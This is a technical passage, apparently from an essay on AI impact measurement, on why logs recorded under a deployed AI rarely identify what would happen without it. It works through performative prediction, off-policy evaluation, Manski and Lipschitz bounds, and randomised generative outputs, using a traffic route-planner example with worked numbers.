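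The framework also omits the case in which no model is deployed, which an impact penalty needs. Boeken and colleagues point out that the distribution map only covers deploying one model or another. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, in the framework's basic form, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first, so the framework can't account for drivers who learned about the lane from last year's version.

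### More data, and changes with other causes

Collecting more logs under the AI would not solve this problem. Gower-Winter and Krempl study a different case, in which more data does help. They assign predictions at random and ask how many cases it takes to detect that the predictions affect the outcome. If the outcome occurs in 50% of cases after one prediction and 60% after the other, their formula gives about 190 cases per group. If the rates are 50% and 51%, it gives about 19,200. Effects too small to detect with the available number of cases fall in what they call "regions of indistinguishability", which shrink as the number of cases grows.

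A longer log does not narrow the range of baselines compatible with the planner's data. It only gives a more precise estimate of the 900, which was never in doubt. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that if hospitals keep retraining risk scores on patients who already have a score, the total loss from the resulting errors grows at least in proportion to the number of patients. The loss per patient therefore does not fall towards zero as the hospital's database grows.

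Adding users can make the baseline harder to estimate, because each new user adds data to the log but leaves one fewer person who drives unaided. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a broadly similar trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

Ordinary change over time also makes the baseline hard to recover, because logs mix it with the AI's effects. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes performative drift, which a model's own predictions cause, from intrinsic drift, which has other causes such as a growing population. Standard drift detectors can detect that the data have changed but cannot distinguish between the two. For example, traffic on the lane rose from 600 to 900 cars in both cities, so a detector would flag the same change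 in each. In the first city, the planner caused 200 of the additional cars and unrelated factors caused 100, while in the second, unrelated factors caused all 300. According to Liley and colleagues, naive retraining fails because of this confusion. The analyst sees that the old model no longer fits and blames a changing world, when the cause is the intervention that the model prompted.

In the route-planner example, the planner and other causes have both been changing traffic for two years, and the logs record only their combined effect. If only one of them had changed traffic, we would know the baseline. It would still be the 600 cars counted before the launch if the planner were the only cause, or today's 900 if the planner had affected nobody.

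## What can be learned when the AI's predictions vary?

If the planner offers the lane to some drivers and the main road to others who are otherwise alike, we can estimate from its logs how much the offer matters. Research on performative prediction has worked out when such variation identifies the effect of one prediction compared with another, and in some cases the AI doesn't need to randomise anything. An impact baseline also requires comparing a prediction with no prediction, which takes an assumption that these results do not provide.

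### Predicting from predictions

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses the example of a lender that predicts whether applicants will default. A high predicted risk leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. An applicant's features X therefore affect the outcome Y both directly and through the prediction Ŷ. The paper assumes that predictions change outcomes but not features, and that a model affects an applicant only through the prediction it gives that applicant. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) named this setting "outcome performativity". In its example, a score for a student's chance of graduating can affect whether the student graduates but not the student's past test results.

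The quantity to identify is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if somebody set their prediction to ŷ. An analyst who knows M can evaluate a new model before deployment by inserting the prediction it would give each person.

An analyst who ignores the prediction and fits Y to X alone will make errors when the model changes. Suppose that

Y = g₁(X) + αŶ + noise,

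where α is the strength of performativity. While the lender uses a predictor f_θ, the best model of Y given X is g₁(x) + αf_θ(x). If the lender then switches to another predictor, f_φ, the average outcome becomes g₁(x) + αf_φ(x), and the analyst's expected squared error rises by

α² · E[(f_θ(X) − f_φ(X))²].

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds proportional to this expression for a broader class of loss functions. For example, if α is 0.5 and every new prediction differs from the old one by 0.2, the squared error rises by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, equivalent to an error of 0.1 per person. Doubling either α or the distance between the predictors quadruples the increase. A larger training set would not reduce this increase, because the analyst's model was already the best possible for the old predictor.

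The remedy they study is to record each prediction and use it as an additional input when modelling the outcome, which they call predicting from predictions. It fails if the deployed predictor is an ordinary deterministic function. Every applicant with features x then receives the same prediction, f_θ(x), so the data contain no similar applicants with a different one. The function

h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f_θ(x)),

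which ignores its second input, fits the data exactly as well as M does. This is a failure of overlap, with predictions in the role of actions.

In a simulation, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took people's features from US Census data, generated outcomes from a linear equation with a known α, and trained on 200,000 cases. When the predictor was deterministic and linear, the fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, estimating it as (1 + α)Ŷ. Under a new predictor, this model made large errors even when α was small, and a model that left the prediction out did better. The method requires logged predictions, but including them in the model can make its forecasts worse if nothing separates their effect from that of the features.

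### Three conditions that separate the effects

The most direct solution is for the lender to add random noise to each predicted risk. Similar applicants then receive different predictions, and M(x, ŷ) is identifiable for every ŷ that the noise could have produced at x. This requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship. Laplace noise, which some systems add to protect privacy, can take any value and so identifies M everywhere. If the noise never exceeds five percentage points, M is identifiable only within five points of the original prediction. In the simulations even a little noise was enough, though they used 200,000 cases. A lender may be unable to use this method because it would make interest rates partly random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently prevents.

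The second condition is overparameterisation, which here means that the deployed predictor is more complex than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the true relationship is Y = x + 0.5Ŷ and the predictor is f(x) = x² + x. The logs then show

Y = 1.5x + 0.5x².

An analyst who assumes that the direct effect is linear fits Y = ax + bŶ. Only the prediction contains x², so b must be 0.5. Matching the terms in x gives a + b = 1.5, so a must be 1. The analyst has recovered the true values of a and b from a deterministic predictor. If the predictor had been f(x) = x, the analyst could have learned only the sum a + b from the logs.

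This result depends entirely on the assumption of linearity. The logs would be the same if predictions had no effect and the features alone gave Y = 1.5x + 0.5x². Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider the general condition reasonable because modern predictors are often very complex and nothing suggests that the direct effect has the same structure. But this can't be confirmed from the logs, and complicated direct effects are not unusual in human behavior.

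The third condition applies when predictions are discrete, as when the planner offers either the lane or the main road. Suppose it offers the lane whenever the predicted saving is at least a minute. Drivers with predicted savings of 59 and 61 seconds are nearly identical but get different offers. If 10% of the first group and 80% of the second take the lane, the offer probably accounts for the 70-percentage-point difference. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It requires everything else that affects the outcome to vary smoothly across the threshold. By itself, it identifies the effect only for people near the threshold. Extending the estimate to everybody requires separability, meaning that the effect of the prediction does not depend on the features.

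In the Census simulations, when any one of the conditions held, predicting from predictions matched a model trained directly on data from the new predictor. These tests confirm the mathematics and show that ordinary learning methods can make use of it. The simulated outcomes came from separable equations, however, so the tests provide no evidence that real outcomes are separable. Even with the conditions satisfied and 5,000 training cases, the error grew as the new predictor moved further from the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method for small updates to a deployed model, and removing the model altogether is a much larger change.

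The method also relies on the no-interference assumption, which road traffic violates. Learning how one driver responds to a different prediction therefore does not show what happens when everyone gets a new planner. For this reason, Kehrenberg and colleagues note that car navigation is not a straightforward case of outcome performativity. An analyst could treat the whole street as the unit and its daily traffic count as the outcome, which would include the effects its drivers have on one another. But that leaves far fewer cases to learn from, and traffic on one street may still affect traffic on the next.

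### Shocks that reach the AI's actions

A street observed over many days has one advantage over a large set of separate drivers, which is that the analyst can follow the planner's response to events. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, use such responses to estimate a platform's influence without randomised actions. Their model has two equations:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

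uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁).

In their main example, xₜ is what a user watches in week t and uₜ is the number of videos the platform recommends in each category. The function f describes how viewing carries over from one week to the next, and g is the effect of recommendations. The platform sets its next action by responding to viewing through h and to its own previous action through r. The term ξₜ is a shock from outside, such as a news event or a new trend. The effect of action u compared with action u′ is

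E[xₜ | do(uₜ₋₁ = u)] − E[xₜ | do(uₜ₋₁ = u′)] = g(u) − g(u′).

The platform bases its actions on past viewing, and past viewing also affects future viewing directly. If uₜ₋₁ depended only on xₜ₋₁, nobody could separate g from f.

For the lane, let xₜ be the number of cars on day t and uₜ the number of drivers to whom the planner offers the lane. An analyst wants to know how Tuesday's offers affect Wednesday's count. On some Mondays an accident elsewhere sends extra cars down the lane. The planner responds to the count but also partly repeats its previous action, so Tuesday's offers still reflect what happened on Monday. A separate shock on Tuesday, such as rain, can make Tuesday's count the same after a busy Monday as after a quiet one. The analyst compares Tuesdays with equal counts but different numbers of offers. In this model Monday can affect Wednesday only through Tuesday's count and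 offers, so any average difference in Wednesday's count is due to the offers.

Suppose the true relationship is

xₜ = 280 + 0.6xₜ₋₁ + 0.4uₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

Among Tuesdays with 900 cars, those with 250 offers are followed by an average of 920 cars on Wednesday, and those with 150 offers by an average of 880. Dividing the difference of 40 cars by the difference of 100 offers recovers the coefficient of 0.4.

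Cheng and colleagues prove that two consecutive shocks are enough if the shocks can push consumption to any value and the platform responds strongly enough that they produce its full range of actions. One shock is not enough in general. If only Monday's traffic varied for outside reasons, it would determine both the count and the offers on Tuesday, so the analyst would find no Tuesdays with equal counts and different offers. When all four functions are linear, one shock can be enough if the analyst observes a longer sequence and the platform's responses satisfy a rank condition. In the lane example, this condition requires only that the planner react to the count and retain some memory of its earlier actions.

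They tested the approach on a simulated recommender with 2,000 users and four topics, estimating the average rating one user would give to items on a particular topic. When the recommender kept learning from ratings, the estimate was 4.74, against a true value of about 4.76. This estimate controlled only for the most recent rating, although users' reactions in the simulation depended on their last three recommendations. Controlling for three ratings would have matched the simulation more closely, but 4 of the 27 combinations needed for that calculation never occurred in 751 rounds, and the resulting estimate was worse.

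Running the lane equation forward can also simulate a long period without offers. With 200 offers a day, the count stays at 900. If the offers stop, it falls to 820 the next day, then to 772 and 743, and settles at 280/(1 − 0.6) = 700. The invented coefficients reproduce both the count of 820 in the switched-off world and the count of 700 in the never-deployed world. The effect that Cheng and colleagues define covers a single step, so it is 80 cars here, while the planner's full impact is 200. The equation can recover the larger figure only if it holds over the whole period and past advice affects each day's count only through the previous day's count.

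It also requires that a planner that never offers the lane have the same effect as no planner. Such a planner still gives drivers other routes, and some of those it guides along the main road might have found the lane by themselves. Suppose that without the planner the constant in the equation would be 320 instead of 280. The lane would then carry 800 cars a day if the planner had never been deployed, and every observation made with the planner running would be unchanged.

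### When no prediction is shown

Boeken and colleagues separate the two comparisons by name. Their retraining effect is the difference between deploying a new model and deploying the old one:

ρ(θ′, θ) = E[Y | do(D = 1, Θ = θ′)] − E[Y | do(D = 1, Θ = θ)].

The deployment switch D equals 1 in both terms. An analyst who knows M can calculate ρ for any pair of models that affect outcomes through their predictions. The deployment effect also involves D = 0, where a separate function produces the outcome. Boeken and colleagues describe the D = 0 case as their extension of the setting that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied.

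Suppose the planner shows each driver an estimate ŷ, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the lane is quicker. After a perfect experiment with randomised estimates, an analyst knows that

P(driver takes the lane) = 0.2 + 0.5ŷ.

This example ignores any effect drivers have on one another. If the average estimate is 0.6, half the drivers take the lane. Showing everybody an estimate of 0 would reduce this to 20%, and showing everybody an estimate of 1 would raise it to 70%. The analyst can calculate the result of any other set of estimates in the same way.

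The formula still doesn't determine how many drivers would take the lane if the screen showed no estimate, because an estimate of 0 is strong advice against the lane and a blank screen gives no advice. If 30% of drivers would take the lane unaided, the planner raises its use by 20 percentage points. If 60% would, the planner lowers it by 10. The experiment is compatible with both, so even someone who knew the formula perfectly couldn't tell whether the planner raises or lowers use of the lane.

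To close the gap, the analyst has to assume that no prediction has the same average effect as some known prediction ŷ₀:

E[Y | X = x, do(D = 0)] = M(x, ŷ₀).

M must also be identifiable at ŷ₀, either because the data include that prediction or because an assumption about the shape of M extends to it.

The assumption is plausible for some systems. In the video example, the action is a count of recommendations, so zero is the lowest value on its scale. A user who gets no recommendations in any category is in much the same position as a user of a site without a recommender, at least if the rest of the page stays the same. Setting only one category to zero is different, because the platform would probably fill the space with something else. In Cheng and colleagues' simulated recommender, no action corresponds to zero. The action is the topic of the recommended item and the outcome is the user's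 rating of that item, so there is no rating if the platform recommends nothing.

The assumption also works for Boeken and colleagues' patient alarm. They represent the period without the alarm by setting every prediction to 0. In their example, neither a prediction of 0 nor the absence of a prediction leads to treatment. But real doctors who had come to rely on an alarm might take its silence as a sign that a patient is safe, and check less often than they did before they had it. A silent alarm would then not reproduce their earlier behaviour.

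For most scores, a zero is itself a strong prediction about a person. A lender without a credit model still has to set an interest rate, and would be unlikely to treat every applicant as certain to repay. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, has the same problem. It used more than 40 student features to give schools a risk score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Perdomo and others used predicting from predictions when they evaluated the system. If its warnings worked, a higher predicted risk should have made a given pupil less likely to drop out, because the school would have stepped in.

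Such a test compares a high score with a low one, but without the system teachers would have had no score and relied on their own judgement. A low score might reassure a teacher who would otherwise have worried about the pupil. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically record what schools did. An analyst therefore has little evidence for treating any particular score as equivalent to no score.

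Some information about people's unaided judgement would help. Suppose drivers without the planner would estimate the chance that the lane is quicker at 0.4 on average. If they acted on their own estimates as they act on the planner's, 40% of them (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) would take the lane. This calculation requires measuring people's own estimates and assuming that they trust themselves as much as they trust the planner. Two years of using the planner may also have changed both their estimates and their trust in themselves.

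A weaker assumption is that the baseline, the share of drivers who would take the lane without the planner, lies between the shares who take it when the planner gives its lowest and highest possible estimates. This gives an identified range of 20% to 70% for the baseline and −20 to +30 percentage points for the planner's effect. Even this assumption could be wrong, because drivers who had never used the planner might not know that the lane existed, and then perhaps 5% would take it.

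### Tests and confidence intervals

Recent statistical work on performativity has the same limit, although it solves other practical problems. Analysts can run Gower-Winter and Krempl's random-assignment test before deploying a model. The test compares outcomes between cases that receive a prediction of 0 and cases that receive a prediction of 1.

However, both groups receive a prediction. Suppose a medical score prompts patients to see a doctor whichever result they get, and 30% of patients in each group have a bad outcome. The test detects no effect, even if 50% would have had a bad outcome without any score. Finding no difference between the groups therefore does not show that the AI has no impact. The test can also miss effects that cancel out. If a prediction of 1 raises the outcome rate by ten points for half the population and lowers it by ten points for the other half, the group averages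 are equal. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge this second problem, which arises because their test assumes a uniform effect.

They also applied the test to data from a Japanese fashion website that randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000. The test compares positions on a page of recommendations, so none of its groups consists of visitors who saw no recommendations.

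Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, address uncertainty in models that developers retrain repeatedly. An error in one round affects the deployed model, which affects the next round's data, so errors carry over. For a model with a single parameter, the variance of the estimate, scaled by sample size, follows

Vₜ₊₁ = J²Vₜ + S,

where S comes from the current sample and J is the amount by which the next fitted parameter moves when the deployed one moves by a small unit. Standard methods leave out the first term.

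In a simulated lending market with strong feedback, J was about 0.57. The variance then settles near S/(1 − 0.57²), or 1.48 times S, so the true standard error is about 1.22 times the estimate from a standard method. A nominal 95% interval should therefore contain the right value about 89% of the time. It did so in 88.8% of 10,000 simulated runs, while the corrected interval of Gao and colleagues did so in 94.7%. The correction made almost no difference where feedback was weak, including in an experiment on a language model that learned when to use a slower mode of answering.

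The corrected intervals are for the model's parameters after a given number of retraining rounds, or for the performatively stable model that retraining approaches. To estimate J when they do not know how the data respond to the model, Gao and colleagues deploy slightly altered versions of the current model and compare the resulting data. This measures how the world responds to small changes in a model that stays in use. If a developer applied the method to the planner's traffic model in a city where the lane carries 900 cars, the interval could be narrow and correct, but it would be the same whether the lane would have carried 700 or 800 cars without the planner.

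## Can off-policy evaluation estimate the effect of doing nothing?

Off-policy evaluation is a set of methods for estimating the results of one rule for choosing actions, the target policy, from data recorded under another, the logging policy. To estimate an inaction baseline, an analyst takes "always do nothing" as the target policy. The planner's logs can be used for this if it sometimes leaves a request unanswered, with a random draw deciding when, because they will then include drivers who chose a route without its advice. Varying the planner's predictions does not show what drivers do without a prediction.

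### Reweighting the cases with no action

The inverse-propensity estimator uses the logged cases in which the AI happened to do what the target policy would have done. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, writes it as

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)] · Rᵢ,

where Xᵢ is the situation in case i, Aᵢ the AI's action, Rᵢ the outcome, π the target policy and π₀ the logging policy. "Always do nothing" gives the no-op a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0. Cases in which the AI acted therefore drop out of the sum, and each no-op case gets a weight of 1/π₀(no-op | Xᵢ).

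Suppose the planner receives 1,000 requests from drivers who could use the lane, and leaves each one unanswered with a probability of 5%. Fifty drivers see a blank screen, and 10 of them take the lane. Each of the 10 has a weight of 20, so the estimate is

(10 × 20) / 1,000 = 0.2.

About 20% of these drivers would take the lane if they got no answer. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 32%. The interval is wide for a log with 1,000 entries because only 50 of them provide any information about what drivers do without an answer.

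Dividing 10 by 50 would have given the same answer here, since every driver had the same chance of a blank screen. The weights matter when the chances differ. Suppose half the drivers live near the lane and get a blank screen 8% of the time, while the other half live further away and get one 2% of the time. Of the 40 nearby drivers with a blank screen, 16 take the lane, and none of the 10 distant drivers do. The unweighted share is 16 out of 50, or 32%, which is too high because nearby drivers are overrepresented. The weighted estimate is (16/0.08)/1,000 = 0.2, or 20%, which is the correct average of 40% for nearby drivers and zero for distant ones.

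The doubly robust estimator adds a model, q̂(x, a), that predicts the outcome of action a in situation x. For "always do nothing", it is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { q̂(Xᵢ, no-op) + (1[Aᵢ = no-op] / π₀(no-op | Xᵢ)) · (Rᵢ − q̂(Xᵢ, no-op)) }.

The first term is the model's prediction for every driver, and the second uses the no-op cases to correct it. Suppose the model predicts that 30% of drivers would take the lane unaided. That would be 15 of the 50 drivers with a blank screen, but only 10 took it. Multiplying the shortfall of 5 by 20 gives 100 drivers in 1,000, so the estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The method is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right.

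*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) tested these estimators on a simulated office assistant that chose among eleven software tools. The logging policy sometimes picked a permitted option at random, and one option was to abstain. At first, the doubly robust estimator had the smallest average error in all nine settings. Li then gave the prediction model a fuller measure of each outcome, and in one setting the model alone had a smaller error than the doubly robust estimator (0.014 against 0.027). When conditions changed after training, the doubly robust estimator had a much smaller error than the model alone (0.023 against 0.095).

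Abstaining is easy to evaluate in Li's simulation because its value is defined as zero and every task starts with a fresh database. But drivers who get no answer still drive somewhere, and finding out where requires data on such drivers.

### When the AI always acts

If the planner answers every request, the inverse-propensity sum for "always do nothing" has no terms and the estimate is zero. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, restate a general formula for this error, which Sachdeva and colleagues had proved in 2020:

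bias = −E[ Σ π(a | X) · δ(X, a) ],

where the sum runs over the actions that the logging policy never takes in situation X, and δ(X, a) is the average outcome of action a there. "Deficient support" is their term for a failure of overlap. If the no-op is missing everywhere, the bias is minus the entire quantity of interest. An analyst who trusted the formula would conclude that the lane would be empty without the planner, and would charge the planner for all 900 cars.

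An estimate from a log with some no-ops can also be wrong, and the error is harder to notice. Suppose the company switches the planner off for the whole city at random times outside rush hour, but never during it. If a day-long pause would leave 820 cars on the lane, 630 outside rush hour and 190 during it, the estimator gives 630, and its output doesn't show that the 190 rush-hour cars are missing.

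The doubly robust estimator has a different bias. When the logs contain no cases of the AI doing nothing, the estimator returns the model's prediction for that action uncorrected, including any error in it. A model trained only on answered requests will still produce a number for an unanswered one, but that number depends on how the software extrapolates. Li's evaluator avoids this by reporting a policy's value as "not identified" when the policy uses a tool that was never used in the logs.

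An AI can also have the option to do nothing but never take it. Li gave two small language models 200 tasks, with the option of choosing no tool. No tool was suitable for 128 of the tasks, but neither model abstained on any of them. Logs from such a system would contain no examples of inaction.

Tamano proposes a partial remedy that uses earlier situations. Suppose the planner always answers when the main road is jammed but is sometimes silent when it is clear. Every driver in a jam today gets an answer, but some drivers who were in a jam last week get silence today because their road is now clear. Tamano therefore bases the weights on the probability of each action given the earlier situation. The resulting estimate is unbiased if, for a given earlier situation and action, the prediction model's error does not depend on the current situation. This condition would fail if the model were worse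 at predicting unaided drivers in jams than on clear roads. The remedy also fails if the planner has never been silent, because the probability of silence is then zero whatever happened last week.

### From a brief pause to a long absence

An estimate of 0.2 describes a driver who gets no answer once, whereas the never-deployed world has no planner on any day. For a sequence of decisions, every step has to match the target policy, so the probabilities multiply. With a 5% chance of a no-op each day, the probability of ten idle days in a row is

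0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 / 10,000,000,000,000,

or about one history in 10 trillion. Two years of records for 100,000 drivers contain 7.3 million separate ten-day histories, so there would almost certainly be no match. If one did turn up, it would have a weight of 10 trillion, and the entire estimate would depend on a single driver. With a 50% chance of a no-op, one history in 1,024 would match, which makes about 7,100 in this city. But the company would have to leave half of all requests unanswered, and two full years without an answer would still occur in only about one history in 10²²⁰.

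Even those 7,100 histories would come from drivers who lost the planner while others kept it. To learn about a city without the planner, the company would have to make one random draw each morning to decide whether to switch it off for everyone. With a 5% chance each day, the planner would be off for about 36 days in two years, and most of those days would be isolated.

Isolated idle days show the effect of a brief pause. In the traffic equation used earlier, the count falls to 820 after one idle day and approaches 700 only after a long absence. Averaging over isolated idle days therefore gives a baseline close to 820, however many the logs contain. Drivers who lose the planner for a day expect it back the next day, so they have little reason to buy a map or install another app. Li similarly warns that changing a software agent's first action can alter every later state, so an estimator for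 single decisions does not carry over to a whole sequence.

This gap can be closed with a Markov assumption, which says that tomorrow's state depends only on today's state and action. The analyst can then use single idle days that start at different levels, such as 900 or 820 cars, to estimate the next day's level from each. Linking these steps lets the analyst calculate the result of an absence of any length without having observed one. The data required no longer grow exponentially with the length of the absence.

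The drawback is that the state must include everything that carries over from the past. If the state is only the number of cars, a public holiday and the third day of a shutdown count as the same state when both have 750 cars. But on the holiday drivers have the planner and are staying at home, while during the shutdown they are finding their own way. The analyst could expand the state to include drivers' habits, their knowledge of the lane and the apps they use. However, few logs record these, and each addition makes matching days harder to find.

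The logs must also contain idle days that begin in the states a long absence of the planner would pass through. With a 5% chance each day, two idle days in a row happen about twice in two years, and three in a row have less than a 10% chance of happening in that time. Apart from days that are quiet for other reasons, the logs would show the fall from 900 to 820 and perhaps the next one to 772. They would fit a rule under which the count keeps falling to 700 just as well as one under which it stops at 772 because the remaining drivers have adopted the lane for good. The planner's impact is 200 cars under the first rule and 128 under the second.

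### Bounds in place of an estimate

An analyst who doesn't want to extrapolate can report an identified range, meaning every value of the baseline that is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. The simplest assumption is that the outcome has known limits. The economist Charles Manski published worst-case bounds of this kind in 1990. If the lane can carry between 0 and 2,000 cars a day and the logs contain no idle days, the planner's impact lies between

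900 − 2,000 = −1,100 and 900 − 0 = 900.

These bounds are safe, but they do not show whether the planner adds cars to the lane or removes them.

They become narrower when some cases do have overlap. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, divide people by their probability p of receiving a treatment, given their recorded characteristics. Where p is close to neither 0 nor 1, the method estimates the effect in the usual way, assuming that the records include every common cause of treatment and outcome. For everybody else it uses the worst case. On a scale where outcomes run from 0 to 1, the width of the bounds is

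P(p ≤ c) + P(p ≥ 1 − c),

where c is the threshold for "close". The bounds are therefore as wide as the share of people without overlap. When everyone always has the planner, p is 1 for all drivers and the width is 1, or 2,000 cars. The formula then gives the same range of −1,100 to 900.

The planner that sometimes pauses outside rush hour allows a better estimate. Suppose that 900 cars use the lane on a normal day, 700 of them outside rush hour, and that pauses reduce the 700 to 630, an effect of 70. The other 200 pass during rush hour. With the planner paused, that number could be anywhere from 0 to the lane's capacity of 250, so the rush-hour effect is between 200 − 250 = −50 and 200 − 0 = 200. The total effect is therefore between 20 and 270 cars. The whole range is above zero, so the planner adds traffic, at least compared with a brief pause. A common alternative is to drop the cases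 without overlap, which would give a single figure of 70, but only for the hours outside rush hour.

Susmann and colleagues apply their bounds to 5,735 hospital patients, of whom 2,184 received a heart catheter within a day of admission. Some patients were almost certain to get the catheter, or almost certain not to, which gave a few of them very large weights. A standard doubly robust interval for the effect on 30-day survival covered every possible value, from −1 to 1. The new method gave an interval of −0.10 to −0.03, so the catheter appears to have reduced survival by between 3 and 10 percentage points. The method worked because very few patients lacked overlap, whereas the entire population lacks it when everyone uses an AI all the time.

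### Assuming that similar cases behave alike

Worst-case bounds allow behaviour at 8:30 to be completely different from behaviour at 8:00. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, rule out such jumps with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the average outcome μ can change between situations:

|μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂).

Here d is a distance between situations and L is the maximum rate of change. For a situation x in which the AI never took the action, the condition gives

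max over j of [μ(xⱼ) − L·d(x, xⱼ)] ≤ μ(x) ≤ min over j of [μ(xⱼ) + L·d(x, xⱼ)],

where each xⱼ is a situation in which the AI did sometimes take it.

For example, suppose the planner is never silent between 8:00 and 9:00. When it is silent just before 8:00, 12% of drivers take the lane, and when it is silent just after 9:00, 20% do. If this share can change by at most 10 percentage points an hour, the figure at 8:30 must be within 5 points of both, so it is between 15% and 17%. Without that limit, the worst-case range would be 0% to 100%. The narrower range is valid only if the limit holds, and a rush-hour jam could break it by making many drivers turn off at once.

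Khan and colleagues tested their method on visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. They kept a subset of the records to imitate a more selective policy, under which some users never saw the less promising articles. They used this subset to estimate the click rate for policies that would show those articles to more users. The subset had no relevant data for between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits, depending on the policy. With L = 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than worst-case bounds. Extrapolating from a fitted model overestimated the click rate, and the researchers could check this because the articles in the original data were chosen at random.

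Choosing L takes judgement. On another dataset, about yeast proteins, L = 1 was too strict. In samples of 2,000, the fitted outcomes satisfied the condition less than 1% of the time. Data from situations with overlap can show that L is too small but not that it is large enough, because behaviour may change faster where the AI never took the action. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend trying several values and checking how strong an assumption each conclusion needs.

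### How far is an AI output from no AI?

The Yahoo result depends on having observed how at least one user responded to each article. The distance d is measured between users, and a user who saw an article provides evidence about similar users who didn't. If the planner has never been silent for anyone, there are no cases xⱼ of silence to extrapolate from, and the bounds return to the worst case.

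To go further, an analyst would need a measure of distance between actions, so that the effects of the planner's outputs could put bounds on the effect of having no output. Drug doses have such a measure, because taking no drug is a dose of 0 mg, on the same scale as 5 mg. Counts of recommendations also have a natural zero. Suppose that offering the lane to more drivers never reduces the number of cars on it, and that the planner produces 850 cars a day on the setting with the fewest offers. With no offers there would then be at most 850, so the planner adds at least 50. Like the traffic equation, this estimate requires zero offers to have the same effect as no planner.

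Routes, sentences and pictures have no obvious distance from silence. An analyst could treat every pair of different actions as equally far apart, with a distance of 1. Suppose 80% of similar drivers take the lane when the planner offers it, and 10% when it offers the main road. Then L, the most the share can change per unit of distance, must be at least 0.7. If L is exactly 0.7, the share under silence is between 10% and 80%, the same range the analyst would get by assuming that silence falls somewhere between the two offers. If silence is instead at a distance of 2 from both offers, the same L gives a range of 0% to 100%. The logs are identical in both cases, so the analyst cannot use them to tell which distance is right.

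An analyst could use a language model's internal representation of text to measure the distance between a reply and an empty string, but people may respond differently to texts that are close by this measure. Two nearly identical messages can have opposite effects if only one contains the word "not". The analyst could instead call two actions close when people respond to them in similar ways. This is the right distance to use here, but measuring it for silence requires knowing how people behave without the AI. Khan and colleagues also note that average outcomes can differ so much between categories that the condition holds only with a large L, which makes the bounds loose.

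### What randomness in generative systems reveals

Many AI systems already randomise their outputs. A chatbot, for example, samples its words, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows how to use this variation to estimate causal effects without running a separate experiment. For each user, the company logs the output the user saw, another output the system could have produced, and the relative probability of the two. The paper calls these records logged counterfactual exposures.

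Their main example is a language model that writes pitches for loans on a peer-to-peer lending site. It writes two pitches for each potential lender, and a random draw decides which one the lender sees. Let V equal 1 if the pitch that the lender sees is concrete and 0 if it is vague, and let Vᴺ be the same measure for the unseen pitch. With equal chances, the effect is

E[Y | V = 1, Vᴺ = 0] − E[Y | V = 0, Vᴺ = 1],

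where Y is 1 if the lender approves the loan. Suppose 400 lenders have one pitch of each kind. If 60 of the 200 who see the concrete pitch approve, and 40 of the 200 who see the vague one do, concrete pitches raise approval by 10 percentage points.

Comparing everyone who saw a concrete pitch with everyone who saw a vague one could be misleading, because the model may write concrete pitches for people who are generous anyway. Logging the unseen pitch removes this problem, even if nobody has measured generosity, because both kinds of pitch were available for everyone in the two groups of 200. The comparison estimates the effect of concrete pitches as this model writes them, so if its concrete pitches also contain better stories, the 10 points include the effect of the stories.

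Companies can often recover the probabilities afterwards. Some language-model services report them. Otherwise, an analyst can rerun the model on the same prompt until the kind of output the user saw appears a set number of times. If it takes 20 runs to get five concrete pitches, then 20/5 = 4 is an unbiased estimate of the inverse probability. The reruns must use the same model version and settings.

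None of this compares having the AI with having no AI, because both members of each pair are outputs. If the feature of interest is whether the user receives any output, V and Vᴺ both equal 1 for everybody. Athey and colleagues call such pairs tied and drop them, because the random draw makes no difference to the feature. Here that would remove every user. Rerunning the model would show what else it might have written, but not what the lender would have done without a pitch. A refusal is not equivalent to having no AI either, because a message declining to help can itself affect what someone does next.

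The method can estimate the effect of doing nothing when doing nothing is one of the options. Athey and colleagues describe an ordinary drug trial as a special case in which every participant's pair is aspirin and no aspirin. A chatbot company could create similar pairs by randomly withholding some replies. But it would learn only what people do when a single reply fails to arrive, and many would probably retype the question.

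## Can unchanged human behaviour be used to rebuild the baseline?

An AI that changes how people act usually leaves part of the process unchanged. For example, a medical risk score may change which patients a doctor treats without changing the treatment's effect on them. An analyst can learn the unchanged part from logs recorded while the AI was in use. The analyst must still find out how people would act without the AI, which people can sometimes reveal while it is still in use. A more ambitious version of this strategy treats people's preferences as the unchanged part and uses them to predict people's actions.

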